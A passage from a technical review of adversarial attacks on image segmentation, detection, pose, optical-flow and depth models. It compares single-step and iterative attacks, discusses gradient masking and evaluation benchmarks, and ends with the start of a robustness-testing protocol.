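| SegPGD, halfway | 0.025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| CosPGD | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.03 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| EroSeg, first three steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

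All the alternatives to PGD reduce the influence of badly misclassified pixels, though SegPGD reduces it the least. CosPGD and the Jensen–Shannon loss keep a high weight on pixels that have only just become misclassified, which helps to keep them misclassified. DAG and the masked loss lack this safeguard against pixels becoming correct again.

DAG is the only attack in the table that gives confident correct pixels full weight. The others mostly do little to change such a pixel until its confidence falls, usually because of changes aimed at easier pixels. This saves the budget if the attack can't change the pixel's prediction, but slows the attack if it can. ALMA prox has no fixed row because its multipliers adapt to each pixel.

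Reweighting doesn't help when a confident pixel's gradient has rounded to zero, because multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. This may have happened in CRF-RNN, the network with the smoothing layer. PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD, EroSeg and both of Croce's types of loss can all have this problem because they use the softmax probabilities. DAG and ALMA prox use the raw scores instead and should avoid it. They still depend on the network's gradient, though, so they don't help when the gradient of the raw scores itself points in the wrong direction.

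## Does the gap also appear in detection, pose, flow and depth models?

The gap also appears in human pose models and in at least one person detector. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked pose models with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The least affected model kept about 75% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and about 20% after ten steps of an iterative attack. After a hundred steps, every model kept less than 5%. For optical flow, the clearest numbers compare only iterative attacks, so they show that an attack keeps getting stronger with more steps, but not how much a single step achieves.

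These tasks also test whether the explanations that fit segmentation apply to other outputs. In segmentation, each pixel has a fixed place in the label map, and its label is either right or wrong. An attack on a detector can make boxes move, appear or vanish, and an attack on a flow model can always increase a vector's error.

### Why a detector's gradient goes out of date

A detector's output elements are boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Most detectors produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. One-stage detectors predict boxes directly from the image features, without the proposal stage that Faster R-CNN uses. DETR and its successors use a fixed number of learned "object queries", each of which can predict one object.

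Computing a loss first requires matching, which determines which candidate should have found which object. A common rule counts a candidate as an object if its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5, and as background otherwise. DETR instead pairs each object with exactly one query, using the pairing with the lowest total matching cost.

The loss then sums a classification term for every candidate and a position term for the matched ones. An untargeted attacker raises this sum by lowering the scores of matched boxes and moving them off their objects, and by raising the scores of background boxes until the detector reports objects that aren't there.

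The gradient treats the matching as fixed, but the attack moves the boxes. In an invented example, a person fills the horizontal range from 0 to 10, and two candidate boxes have the person's height. Box A covers 0 to 10. Box B covers 6 to 16, which gives it an IoU of 0.25 with the person, so it counts as background. The detector reports a box if its person score is positive. Two input changes, $d_1$ and $d_2$, can each range from −1 to 1, and the scores are

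$$s_A = 2 - 3d_1, \qquad s_B = -1 + 2d_1 + 2d_2.$$

Raising $d_1$ also shifts box B to the left by $5d_1$.

On the clean image, the detector reports A and not B. The gradient of the classification loss raises $d_1$, which lowers A's score and raises B's, and it raises $d_2$ to turn B into a false detection. FGSM therefore moves to $(1, 1)$, where A's score is −1 and the detector no longer reports it. But B now covers 1 to 11 and has a score of 3, so it correctly detects the person, with more confidence than before.

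The table follows PGD with a step size of 0.25, when the attacker repeats the matching before each step.

| Steps taken | $(d_1, d_2)$ | $s_A$ | $s_B$ | IoU of B | B counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0.25 | background |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | background |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | −0.25 | 2 | 0.63 | person |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | −1 | 2 | 0.82 | person |
| 9 | (1, −0.75) | −1 | −0.5 | 0.82 | person |

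After the third step, B counts as a person, so the attack starts to lower its score by reducing $d_2$. After nine steps, both scores are negative and the detector misses the person. The attacker has to recompute both the gradient and the matching, because with the original matching PGD would stop at $(1, 1)$, as FGSM does. DAG avoided this problem by attacking thousands of extra boxes from the start.

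The example shows only that a match can go out of date. A tester could find out how often this happens by counting the candidates whose match changes between the clean image and the FGSM image.

Many detectors also finish by removing duplicates, discarding any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. The usual loss leaves this step out, and the decision to keep or discard a box has no useful gradient anyway. If ten candidate boxes cover a person and the attacker suppresses nine, the detector reports the tenth, which it had previously discarded as a duplicate. The attacker must therefore suppress every candidate to hide an object, but needs only one confident box on empty background to create a false detection.

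Even for a single box, the classification and position terms of the loss have inconsistent gradients, so an attack on their sum is also a compromise between them.

### One step against ten on a person detector

Shah and colleagues compared FGSM with ten iterative steps on two systems that find the joints of several people in an image. The first, a top-down system, uses a Faster R-CNN detector to find the people and a second network, HRNet, to locate the joints in each cropped box. The gradient can't pass through the researchers' cropping and resizing step, so they attacked only the detector and then ran both networks on the perturbed image.

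The second system is bottom-up. One network marks all the joints in the image and gives each a numerical tag. The system then groups joints with similar tags into people. The attack uses the losses for both the joints and the tags.

The score is average precision, which rises with correct poses and falls with false ones, especially those predicted with high confidence. The table gives the score after the attack as a percentage of the clean score, measured on 1,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

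| Budget ε | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down, FGSM | 92.34 | 82.13 | 73.19 | 69.50 | 51.06 |
| Top-down, ten steps | 87.94 | 52.48 | 14.75 | 6.95 | 1.56 |
| Bottom-up, FGSM | 82.39 | 66.93 | 53.81 | 52.01 | 31.59 |
| Bottom-up, ten steps | 48.61 | 7.84 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

On the detector, a ten-step iterative attack with a budget of 1 does about as much damage as FGSM with a budget of 32. In a small user study by the same group, participants hardly ever noticed the change at a budget of 1 and almost always noticed the change at 32.

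The detector results fit the prediction that one step is nearly enough when the budget is tiny. At a budget of 0.25 brightness levels, FGSM causes 64% of the damage that ten steps cause, but at 8 it causes only 33%. The bottom-up system doesn't follow this pattern. FGSM causes 34% of the damage at 0.25 and 48% at 8. Even a change of a quarter of a brightness level is apparently too large for this system's first gradient to remain reliable.

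The iterative attack also stays far ahead at a budget of 32, where FGSM won on Cityscapes. For untargeted attacks, Shah's group found that steps of a third to a half of the budget worked best, so an input value can cross its whole allowed range in four to six steps. The Cityscapes experiment used steps of 1 at every budget. This difference makes it somewhat more plausible that small steps contributed to FGSM's win there, though the task and the networks also differ.

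The top-down and bottom-up systems fail in different ways. The images contain about 2.3 people on average. The bottom-up system detects 2.0 on clean images, 3.9 under FGSM and 119 after ten steps with a budget of 8. The top-down system detects 6.6 on clean images, 10.3 under FGSM and 12.3 after ten steps. Ten steps add only two people to the FGSM count, yet the score falls from 69.50 to 6.95. The extra people can't explain this drop, so ten steps must also make the system miss real people, get their poses wrong or rank false people above them.

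This tests a detector only indirectly. It covers one detector and one class, and it measures damage by the poses that a second network produces from the same perturbed image. The bottom-up and top-down systems also aren't directly comparable, because the attacker could use the gradient of the whole bottom-up network but only of the first half of the top-down system.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests far more detectors, 61 in total, with FGSM and with up to 20 steps of PGD and the basic iterative method, all at 8/255. It plots the scores without listing them. On COCO, most detectors that do well on clean images also do comparatively well under FGSM. The paper describes this relationship under the iterative attacks as weak in one place and absent in another.

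FGSM thus seems to preserve much of the detectors' ranking by clean accuracy, while the iterative attacks disrupt it. This would happen if FGSM removed a similar share of every detector's accuracy and extra steps exposed differences between detectors that clean accuracy doesn't predict. It would also happen if the iterative attacks pushed most scores close to zero, where small differences mean little.

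How well a detector withstands iterative attacks depends on its backbone as well as its architecture. TOOD, a one-stage detector, does relatively well with a Swin-B transformer backbone but is among the weakest with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional one. DINO, GLIP and RTMDet do well only with large backbones. The paper also lists MM Grounding DINO among the more robust detectors, but later says there wasn't enough computing power to test it under attack, so that result is doubtful.

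Two choices could distort the benchmark's comparison of single-step and iterative attacks. Its formula for FGSM moves the image by a step size α instead of the full perturbation budget ε. If α was 0.01, as in the iterative attacks, FGSM used less than a third of that budget. The benchmark also uses generic attacks that run on every architecture, so its iterative attacks may be weaker than specialized ones. The paper acknowledges that attacks designed for detectors might find more errors.

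In one example, PGD makes the detector Deformable DETR detect objects that don't exist, while blur and fog mainly make it miss real ones. These false objects resemble the false people in the bottom-up pose system.

### Body joints

A single-person pose model has only about 16 output elements, one for each joint. On MPII, a dataset of people in everyday activities, PCKh is the share of joints predicted within half a head size of their true positions. Shah and colleagues report PCKh relative to each model's score on clean images, because the models differ in accuracy before any attack.

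Pose models represent joints in two ways. A direct-regression model such as DeepPose outputs two coordinates per joint. A heatmap model outputs a small image for each joint, and the brightest point is the predicted position. Training compares this image with a target that is dark except for a smooth bright spot at the joint's true position.

Picking the brightest point in a heatmap has no useful gradient, so the attacker raises the loss on the whole heatmap. But a second peak does not change the predicted position until it is brighter than the peak at the correct joint. After targeted attacks, Shah's group often found heatmaps with one peak at the correct joint and another at the attacker's target. A single step may therefore change a heatmap a lot without moving the predicted joint.

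The group compared the two designs using the same type of ResNet backbone. After ten attack steps with a budget of 8, the heatmap model kept 17.3% of its clean score and the direct-regression model kept 6.8%. The heatmap model's advantage was even larger under FGSM, according to the paper's curves. Of the two, only the direct-regression model had a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since pretraining made heatmap models more robust in the same experiments.

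Shah and colleagues suggest that a higher coordinate loss directly means larger errors in joint position, while a higher heatmap loss is only loosely related to PCKh. A heatmap also can't place a joint outside the image. The difference may also arise because the heatmap loss adds up thousands of values, whose gradients can partly cancel, while the coordinate loss adds up only about 32. This would fit the theorem by Mao's group, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

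Many heatmap models are stacked hourglasses, which produce a rough set of heatmaps and refine it in further stages. If an attack uses only the final loss, the gradient has to pass back through every stage. When Shah's group added the losses of all the stages, the share of joints that 20-step targeted attacks moved to the target rose from 66.3% to 80.5% for a model with two stages and from 60.5% to 73.0% for one with eight. Errors in early stages carry over to later ones, and the earlier losses give the gradient a shorter path to the image.

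A ten-step attack doesn't affect all joints equally. Averaged over six models, the hips keep 3.1% of their clean score and the ankles 4.8%, but the head keeps 23.6% and the neck 35.4%. The group attributes this to the models having learned where to expect the head, which is in much the same place in most of the cropped images.

An attack that uses no gradient from the test image shows that the changes needed to disrupt different joints conflict less than FGSM's weakness might suggest. Shah and colleagues built a single "universal" perturbation for each model by adding up small sign steps over 25,925 training images. With a budget of 16, these perturbations reduced scores on new images to an average of 9.9% of their clean values, close to the roughly 8% left by ten steps computed separately for each image.

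A single pattern can therefore spoil the predictions for most joints in most images. FGSM, which uses the gradient at one image, does not find such a pattern. For most of the heatmap models, the pattern looks like limbs scattered across the image.

Shah's group also concludes that pose models are more robust than segmentation models, because FGSM lowers PCKh by about 30% but lowered IoU by about 80% in experiments by Arnab's group. The comparison is unfair, as Shah's group partly acknowledges, because a joint can move by almost half a head and still count as correct under PCKh. In later tests by Gu's group, FGSM lowered PSPNet's mIoU by only about half, which is much closer to the pose result. The claim that attacks need more steps against pose models has better support, since ten steps ruined nearly all of PSPNet's output.

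### Optical flow has no finished elements

An optical-flow model estimates motion by comparing two video frames. The usual measure of damage is the mean endpoint error, the average distance between the predicted vectors $f_i$ and the true ones $f_i^*$. If the attacker uses this error as the loss, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{\top}\, \frac{f_i - f_i^*}{\|f_i - f_i^*\|},$$

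where $J_i$ describes how vector $i$ responds to the image. The fraction always has length 1, so every point with any error has the same weight, whether it is off by a tenth of a pixel or by fifty. With squared error, the weight would grow in proportion to the error.

Making an already wrong vector worse still raises the mean endpoint error, so the part of the competition argument about effort wasted on wrong elements does not apply here. Suppose one attack moves a single vector out of ten by 50 pixels, and another moves all ten by 4. The first has the higher mean error, 5 pixels against 4, even though it leaves nine of the ten vectors correct. Which attack is stronger depends on whether the tester cares about average error or the number of wrong points.

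The other part remains, because different points can still need opposite changes to the same input. The first gradient may even create such conflicts unnecessarily. It pushes each vector further in the direction in which it is already slightly wrong, and this can differ between neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring points both move by 10 pixels, and the model predicts

$$f_1 = 10.1 + 5d, \qquad f_2 = 9.9 + 5d.$$

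At $d = 0$, the gradients of the two errors cancel, so FGSM has no direction to follow, even though moving to $d = 1$ or $d = -1$ would make both vectors wrong by about 5 pixels. PGD avoids this problem if its random start is far enough from zero, because both errors then have the same sign and their gradients point in the same direction.

Direct-regression pose models have the same property, yet FGSM hurts them more than it hurts heatmap models. So this cancellation can't be a decisive obstacle to FGSM when a model has a few dozen outputs, though it could matter more in a flow field with hundreds of thousands of vectors.

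In a targeted attack, unlike an untargeted one, a flow vector that has reached its target needs no further change. Agnihotri and colleagues tested targeted attacks on RAFT, a widely used flow model, with a target of zero motion everywhere and a budget of about 8/255. The table shows the mean distance to the target in pixels, so a lower value means a stronger attack. KITTI contains real driving scenes, and Sintel comes from an animated film.

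| Steps | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, CosPGD | Sintel, PGD | Sintel, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

For both attacks, going from three steps to ten cuts the distance by about half or more. Some of that gain comes from being able to move the input further, since three steps of 0.01 from a random start can't take every input value to the edge of the box. FGSM could reach the edge in one step, so the three-step results can't replace an FGSM test.

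CosPGD, which gives more weight to points far from the target, has hardly any advantage over PGD after three or five steps. After 40, it brings the flow clearly closer to the target of zero than PGD does. On Sintel, CosPGD still makes progress between 20 and 40 steps, while PGD makes none. Reweighting therefore seems to help most once many points are near the target, which would fit the explanation that points already at the target interfere with the attack on the rest.

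The untargeted results on KITTI fit this account, because CosPGD and PGD reach about the same mean endpoint error. But CosPGD's weights could also work badly there for another reason, since the softmax can hide large errors in flow vectors. Untargeted attacks on other tasks with continuous outputs give mixed results. The two methods did equally well on image denoising, but CosPGD was clearly stronger on one of two deblurring networks.

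Agnihotri's group argues that CosPGD still spreads its untargeted damage over more points, because it has a lower "F1-all" score at the same mean error. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of the score, which counts the points whose error is above 3 pixels or 5% of the true motion. A lower score therefore means that fewer points are clearly wrong.

A better search may also make reweighting unnecessary. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) introduced PCFA, an attack that lowers the average distance to a target flow without reweighting individual points. Agnihotri and colleagues found that PCFA and CosPGD performed similarly on four flow models after 20 steps. Their test limited the perturbation's L2 length, so its results can't be compared with those in the table.

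Flow attacks were already hard to compare fairly before CosPGD. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that one earlier attack had no effective limit on its perturbations, and that another was weak because its designers wanted it to work in the physical world. They also noted that the field had no clear definition of attack strength.

### Disparity and depth

A disparity model compares two images from side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts horizontally between them. Nearer objects shift more, so the shift gives each object's distance. As in optical flow, the outputs are continuous and the usual score is the endpoint error, so the same reasoning about finished elements applies.

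*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that supports FGSM and four iterative attacks on disparity models. It illustrates FGSM and three 20-step attacks on STTR, a transformer-based model, with one street scene from KITTI. The example shows how the predicted maps change but gives no error values, and a single scene couldn't measure the gap anyway. The stated step size is 0.01 for a budget of 8/255, so, as in the detector benchmark, it is unclear whether FGSM used its full budget.

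The benchmark's main experiments, on ordinary image corruptions, suggest that an FGSM test needs random signs as a control here, as it did on Cityscapes. Added noise raised the mean error of the four tested models from single digits to as much as 100 pixels. That noise is stronger than an 8/255 perturbation, but models this sensitive might also lose accuracy to random changes as large as FGSM's. Without the control, damage that any noise would do may be mistaken for an effect of the single gradient step.

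The choice of score also matters because distance is inversely proportional to disparity. A one-pixel error that lowers disparity from 2 pixels to 1 doubles the estimated distance, while one that lowers it from 50 to 49 increases the distance by only about 2%. If FGSM and PGD damage near and far objects differently, the gap between the two attacks could be small when measured in disparity and large in metres, or the reverse.

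Shah and colleagues attacked a different kind of depth estimate, in a model that first finds a person's joints in the image and then estimates how far away each one is. A ten-step attack on the depth branch alone, with a budget of 8, raised the mean joint error from 60 to 360. An untrained network scores between 300 and 400, so the attacked model estimated depth about as poorly as one with no training. They report only the ten-step attack on this model, and running FGSM on the same branch would show how much of that damage a single step can do.

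## How many steps are enough to trust a robustness figure?

No fixed number of steps is enough for every model. Ten PGD steps usually show that a standard segmentation model fails at 8/255. But a model can keep an mIoU of 14 after 120 PGD steps and still drop below 1 under an attack with a different loss.

A model's true robustness is the lowest score that any perturbation within the budget can produce. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so its result is an upper limit. If an attack leaves an mIoU of 40, the true value is 40 or less. Extra steps are needed only when the score is still above zero, because a score of zero is the true value however many steps the attack took.

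### How DDC-AT lost its robustness

DDC-AT, a training method by Xu, Zhao and Jia (2021), was for a time the best-known defence for segmentation models. Gu's group tested a PSPNet trained this way on VOC and measured an mIoU of 28.46 after 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, and 10.51 after 100 steps. The 10-step figure alone would suggest that the defence partly worked.

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked the Cityscapes version with a budget of 0.03. They compared it with a standard PSPNet and two PSPNets trained using three-step PGD, one on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in DDC-AT, and the other only on attacked images. The table gives the mIoU. The last four attacks all took 120 steps.

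| Model | Clean | PGD6 | PGD120 | Adam | Features only | Features and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| DDC-AT | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 12.96 | 10.89 | 0.53 |
| PGD, half attacked images | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 14.83 | 14.38 | 0.72 |
| PGD, only attacked images | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 11.19 | 35.09 | 13.79 |

Twenty times as many PGD steps halve DDC-AT's score, but only a change of loss brings it close to zero. The attack in the last column, called CIRA+, maximises

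$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, L(x+\delta, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cos\big(h(x+\delta),\, z\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy, $h$ gives the features that the backbone passes to the rest of the network, and $z$ is a random vector. CIRA+ also replaces PGD's sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each input value. Adam isn't the reason for its success, since Adam with cross-entropy alone leaves DDC-AT at 12.96. Attacking only the features leaves it at 10.89, so the attack needs both terms.

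Halmosi and Jelasity argue that a random vector is a good target because it is nearly at right angles to any other vector in a space with so many dimensions. That doesn't hold for their vector, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. Its cosine similarity to a vector with equal entries is about 0.87. The features of a ResNet backbone can't be negative either, so the attack probably works by making them all similarly strong, which would remove the differences the network uses to tell classes apart.

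The results also show how a test can rank models wrongly. DDC-AT scores higher than the model trained only on attacked images under both PGD6 and PGD120, but CIRA+ lowers its score to 0.53, while no single attack brings the other model below 11. CIRA+ is not always the stronger attack, because on the model trained only on attacked images it does less damage than PGD with the same number of steps.

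Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that mixing clean and attacked images in training causes gradient masking. Another of their tests supports this. On the two models trained on mixed images, ALMA prox, an attack with no perturbation budget, failed to make 99% of the pixels wrong for a significant share of images. It did reach that level on the models trained only on attacked images, even though those models were more robust overall. Athalye's group lists the failure of an unlimited attack as one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

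### Three attacks, and how to combine their results

Croce and colleagues later tested DDC-AT on VOC with their ensemble attack, SEA, which reduced the model's mIoU to 0.0 at 8/255 and 0.1 at 2/255. They write that SegPGD still indicates some robustness at 2/255, but in their table it leaves only 3.9% of the pixels correct after 300 steps. A long run of an existing attack was therefore enough to show that this model isn't robust.

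SEA attacks every image three times, with 300 steps and a different loss each time. To combine the results for pixel accuracy, the tester keeps whichever attack leaves the fewest correct pixels on each image. The same rule doesn't work for mIoU, because mIoU pools the pixel counts of the whole test set.

Suppose a model correctly labels all 100 bird pixels in one image and all 500 in another. On the first image, attack A makes the model miss every bird pixel. Attack B leaves 10 of them correctly labeled but makes the model label 900 other pixels as bird.

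| Attack on the first image | Bird IoU on that image | Bird IoU over both images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 500/600 = 83% |
| B | 10/1,000 = 1% | 510/1,500 = 34% |

Attack A looks slightly stronger on the image alone, but B does far more damage to the pooled score. Trying every combination of attacks over a whole test set would take too long, so SEA uses a greedy search:

1. It starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the test set and uses its result for every image.
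2. It goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack's result whenever this lowers the overall mIoU.
3. It repeats the pass until no switch helps, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search needs almost no computation, because it only adds and subtracts pixel counts. It can still miss the worst combination if reaching it requires switching several images at once.

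SEA takes 900 steps in total, so comparing it with a 300-step attack exaggerates the benefit of its new losses. The next table therefore includes the strongest single attack by Croce and colleagues in each row. The values are pixel accuracy on VOC for two UPerNet models.

| Model and budget | SegPGD, 300 steps | Best new attack, 300 steps | SEA, 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.25/255 | 74.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
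| Standard, 0.5/255 | 43.0% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
| Standard, 1/255 | 12.9% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Adversarially trained, 4/255 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| Adversarially trained, 12/255 | 45.3% | 31.5% | 28.1% |

At a perturbation limit of 12/255, SEA lowers accuracy by 17.2 points more than SegPGD, and the gap is still 13.8 points when both attacks take 300 steps. CosPGD, as Croce's group implemented it, leaves accuracy at 56.6%.

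Adding a different kind of attack helps more than repeating the same ones. The Jensen–Shannon attack is the weakest of SEA's three at 12/255, but adding it to the masked attack still lowers accuracy from 31.5% to 29.4%, because it does more damage to some images than the masked attack does. Repeating all of SEA from new random starts changed the result by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

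Croce and colleagues also varied the number of steps in each run from 50 to 500. The damage grew substantially up to 300 steps, but the next 200 lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points. This is a good reason to stop at 300 with these attacks on this model. A stronger attack may still exist, because an attack can also stop improving when it gets stuck, as plain PGD did in case B of the two-pixel example.

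### Ten attacks on 22 defended models

The broadest check of published defences comes from Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. They attacked 22 adversarially trained models at 8/255 and kept the most damaging of ten attacks for each image:

- two attacks of their own, which use Adam for 200 steps. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other makes the model's raw scores less similar to the correct labels.
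- four 300-step attacks from an earlier version of SEA.
- ALMA prox and PDPGD, which look for the smallest successful perturbation.
- DAG with two step sizes, for up to 200 steps each.

Together, these attacks take more than 2,000 steps per image. The last four have no fixed budget, so the researchers cut their perturbations back to 8/255 afterwards, which can make the attacks useless on robust models. For example, DAG didn't lower the score at all on a DeepLabv3 trained only on attacked images.

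Twelve of the 22 models, including four DDC-AT models, were trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. None of them classified more than 0.51% of pixels correctly under attack. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the published DDC-AT and SegPGD-trained models have no robustness. They tested the original DDC-AT models but had to train their own SegPGD versions because the originals weren't public, so the evidence against the models from Gu's group is less direct.

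The strongest attack varied greatly from model to model. On a Cityscapes PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images, ordinary cross-entropy with Adam was strongest on 66.6% of the images, so a tester who had dropped this loss as outdated would have overestimated the model's robustness. On the smaller of two UPerNet models from Croce's group, the four SEA attacks were strongest on 87% of the images.

The two test methods gave similar results on that UPerNet. The ten attacks left 71.84% of its pixels correct, and SEA's three had left 71.7%. The tests share some attacks but prepare the images differently, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the seven or more attacks that SEA lacks evidently didn't reveal a large additional weakness.

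Image preparation can make results from different papers hard to compare. According to Halmosi and colleagues, Xu's and Gu's groups attack overlapping tiles of an image and average the predictions where the tiles overlap, which improves the segmentation. They also average each prediction with the prediction for the mirrored image, but only for clean images. This raises only the clean score, so the attack looks slightly more damaging than it is. Croce's group instead attacks a single crop of 473 by 473 pixels.

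### When a good score hides the loss of small objects

Even a strong attack can produce a misleading robustness figure if the score gives little weight to the errors that matter. In the VOC validation set, 74% of the pixels are background, so a model that labels every pixel as background is 74% accurate. A PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on PGD images has a clean accuracy of 79.26%, but 40.59% on pixels that belong to objects. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 39.25% overall and 8.15% on object pixels.

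The usual mIoU has a related weakness because it pools pixels across all images. If one image has a bird of 10,000 pixels and another has a bird of 100, an attack that erases only the small bird leaves a pooled bird IoU of 99%. Averaging the two images' IoU values gives 50%. The table shows both kinds of mIoU on VOC, before and after the ten attacks.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
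|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, smaller | 92.75 → 71.84 | 72.09 → 32.79 | 74.07 → 13.20 |
| UPerNet, larger | 93.10 → 70.57 | 73.53 → 32.66 | 75.11 → 12.89 |
| PSPNet, only SegPGD images | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |

The UPerNet models are much more robust than the PSPNet by pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU, but all three models are about equal by image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the UPerNet models protect large objects and sacrifice small ones. In their example images, the attacks delete small birds completely but leave more of a large one.

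This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure accuracy by object size. The image-wise score may also drop for another reason. Suppose an image has two classes with an IoU of 90% each, and the attack makes the model label a few pixels as a third, absent class. If the average includes that class with an IoU of zero, the score falls from 90% to 60%, although the model still segments the two real classes almost as well as before. The published formula doesn't specify how to treat classes that are absent from an image. Reporting the share of objects that the model still finds, separately for small and large ones, would settle the question.

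### What 20 steps can establish

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests 76 segmentation models with only 20 steps, but uses three attacks (PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD) and keeps the lowest mIoU of the three. It cites earlier work to argue that 20 steps are enough, especially for comparing models. Almost all the models fail completely at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the paper calls that budget too strong for studying which designs are more robust.

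Twenty steps are enough to show those failures, but the case for stopping there is weaker when a model survives. The adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes lost most of its remaining mIoU between 20 and 100 steps. Short attacks can also make comparisons unreliable, because they may overestimate one model's robustness much more than another's. DDC-AT outranked a more robust model even after 120 PGD steps.

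The same caution applies to the benchmark's results when the perturbation's L2 length is limited, where more of the output stays correct. In those results, models with better clean scores also tend to do better under attack. Longer attacks could confirm this pattern, or show that some of these models are merely harder to attack in 20 steps.

An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, so attack scores can't prove which of two models is more robust. If attacks leave model A at 40 and model B at 30, a better attack might bring A down to 20. Proving that A is at least as robust as B would require a guarantee that no attack can push A below 30. In practice, the comparison is reasonably convincing if the models rank in the same order under several different attacks and longer runs change the scores by much less than the gap between the models.

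The budget also matters. For the adversarially trained UPerNet, the choice of attack made little difference at 4/255 but a large one at 12/255. Attacks differ little when the budget is so low that none can change the predictions for many pixels, or so high that they all succeed. Testers should therefore use most of their computation at budgets where the model has started to fail but still gets many pixels right, which is around 0.5/255 for the standard UPerNet and around 12/255 for the adversarially trained one.

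### Checks that don't rely on the model's own gradient

SEA and the ten attacks in the study by Halmosi and colleagues all rely entirely on the model's gradient, so a misleading gradient could make them all fail. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, also includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs. Croce and colleagues say that designing an efficient attack of this kind for segmentation is a research problem in itself.

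They ran transfer attacks on their most robust Segmenter model, using perturbations computed on two less robust versions. The table shows this model's pixel accuracy on ADE20K, which is 69.1% on clean images.

| Source of the perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Segmenter | 68.8% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Adversarially trained Segmenter | 66.3% | 63.1% | 57.4% |
| The model itself (SEA) | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

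The white-box attack does much more damage than either transfer attack, so there is no sign of gradient masking. The standard Segmenter is a poor source for this check because its perturbations hardly affect the target at any budget. An adversarially trained source makes the test more demanding.

A hard-label attacker has less information about the gradient, because they see only the predicted labels and have to find a perturbation by trial and error. This takes many queries for large images. A crop of 473 by 473 pixels has 671,187 input values, so even an attacker who could see the exact loss would need that many extra predictions to measure a single gradient by changing one value at a time. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one pass of backpropagation. Practical hard-label attacks use fewer queries by changing many values at once, but this gives only a rough estimate of the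 best direction.

Segmentation gives a hard-label attacker more feedback than classification. A small change to the image often leaves a classifier's single label unchanged, but it will probably flip a few of 223,729 pixel labels. Most of that feedback comes from pixels near a decision boundary, so confident pixels remain hard to attack. The tester learns little from a failed hard-label attack, but if the attack finds errors that the white-box attacks missed, the robustness figure from those attacks is wrong.

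Certificates work from the other side and give a lower limit on robustness. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and takes the most frequent label for each pixel. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and a label appears with a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

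can change that pixel's smoothed label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The share of pixels that are both correct and certified is then a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of that length. The tester can only estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

Such a guarantee is of almost no use for a budget of 8/255. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified length is 0.58. A perturbation that changes every value of the 473 by 473 crop by 8/255 has a length of 25.7, about 44 times as much. If every value may change, the guarantee covers a budget of only 0.18/255. It also applies only to the smoothed model, which is slower and usually less accurate than the original.

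The lower limit can be too pessimistic for a structured output. The certificate is based on the worst perturbation for each pixel separately, but a real attacker has to use one perturbation for all of them. Pixels without a certificate may therefore be safe in practice because no single perturbation can flip them all.

### A test protocol

1. **Run FGSM with the full budget, and random signs of the same size as a control for noise.** If FGSM ruins the output, the model isn't robust and the test can end. If much of the output survives, the FGSM score is only a loose upper limit, which can't support a claim of robustness or a ranking. Keep it as a baseline, because an iterative attack that does less damage probably has bad settings or a misleading gradient.
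2. **Run PGD for 20 steps.** Make the steps large enough for an input value to cross the whole box and turn back. Most standard models will fail here at 8/255, and they need no further testing at that budget.
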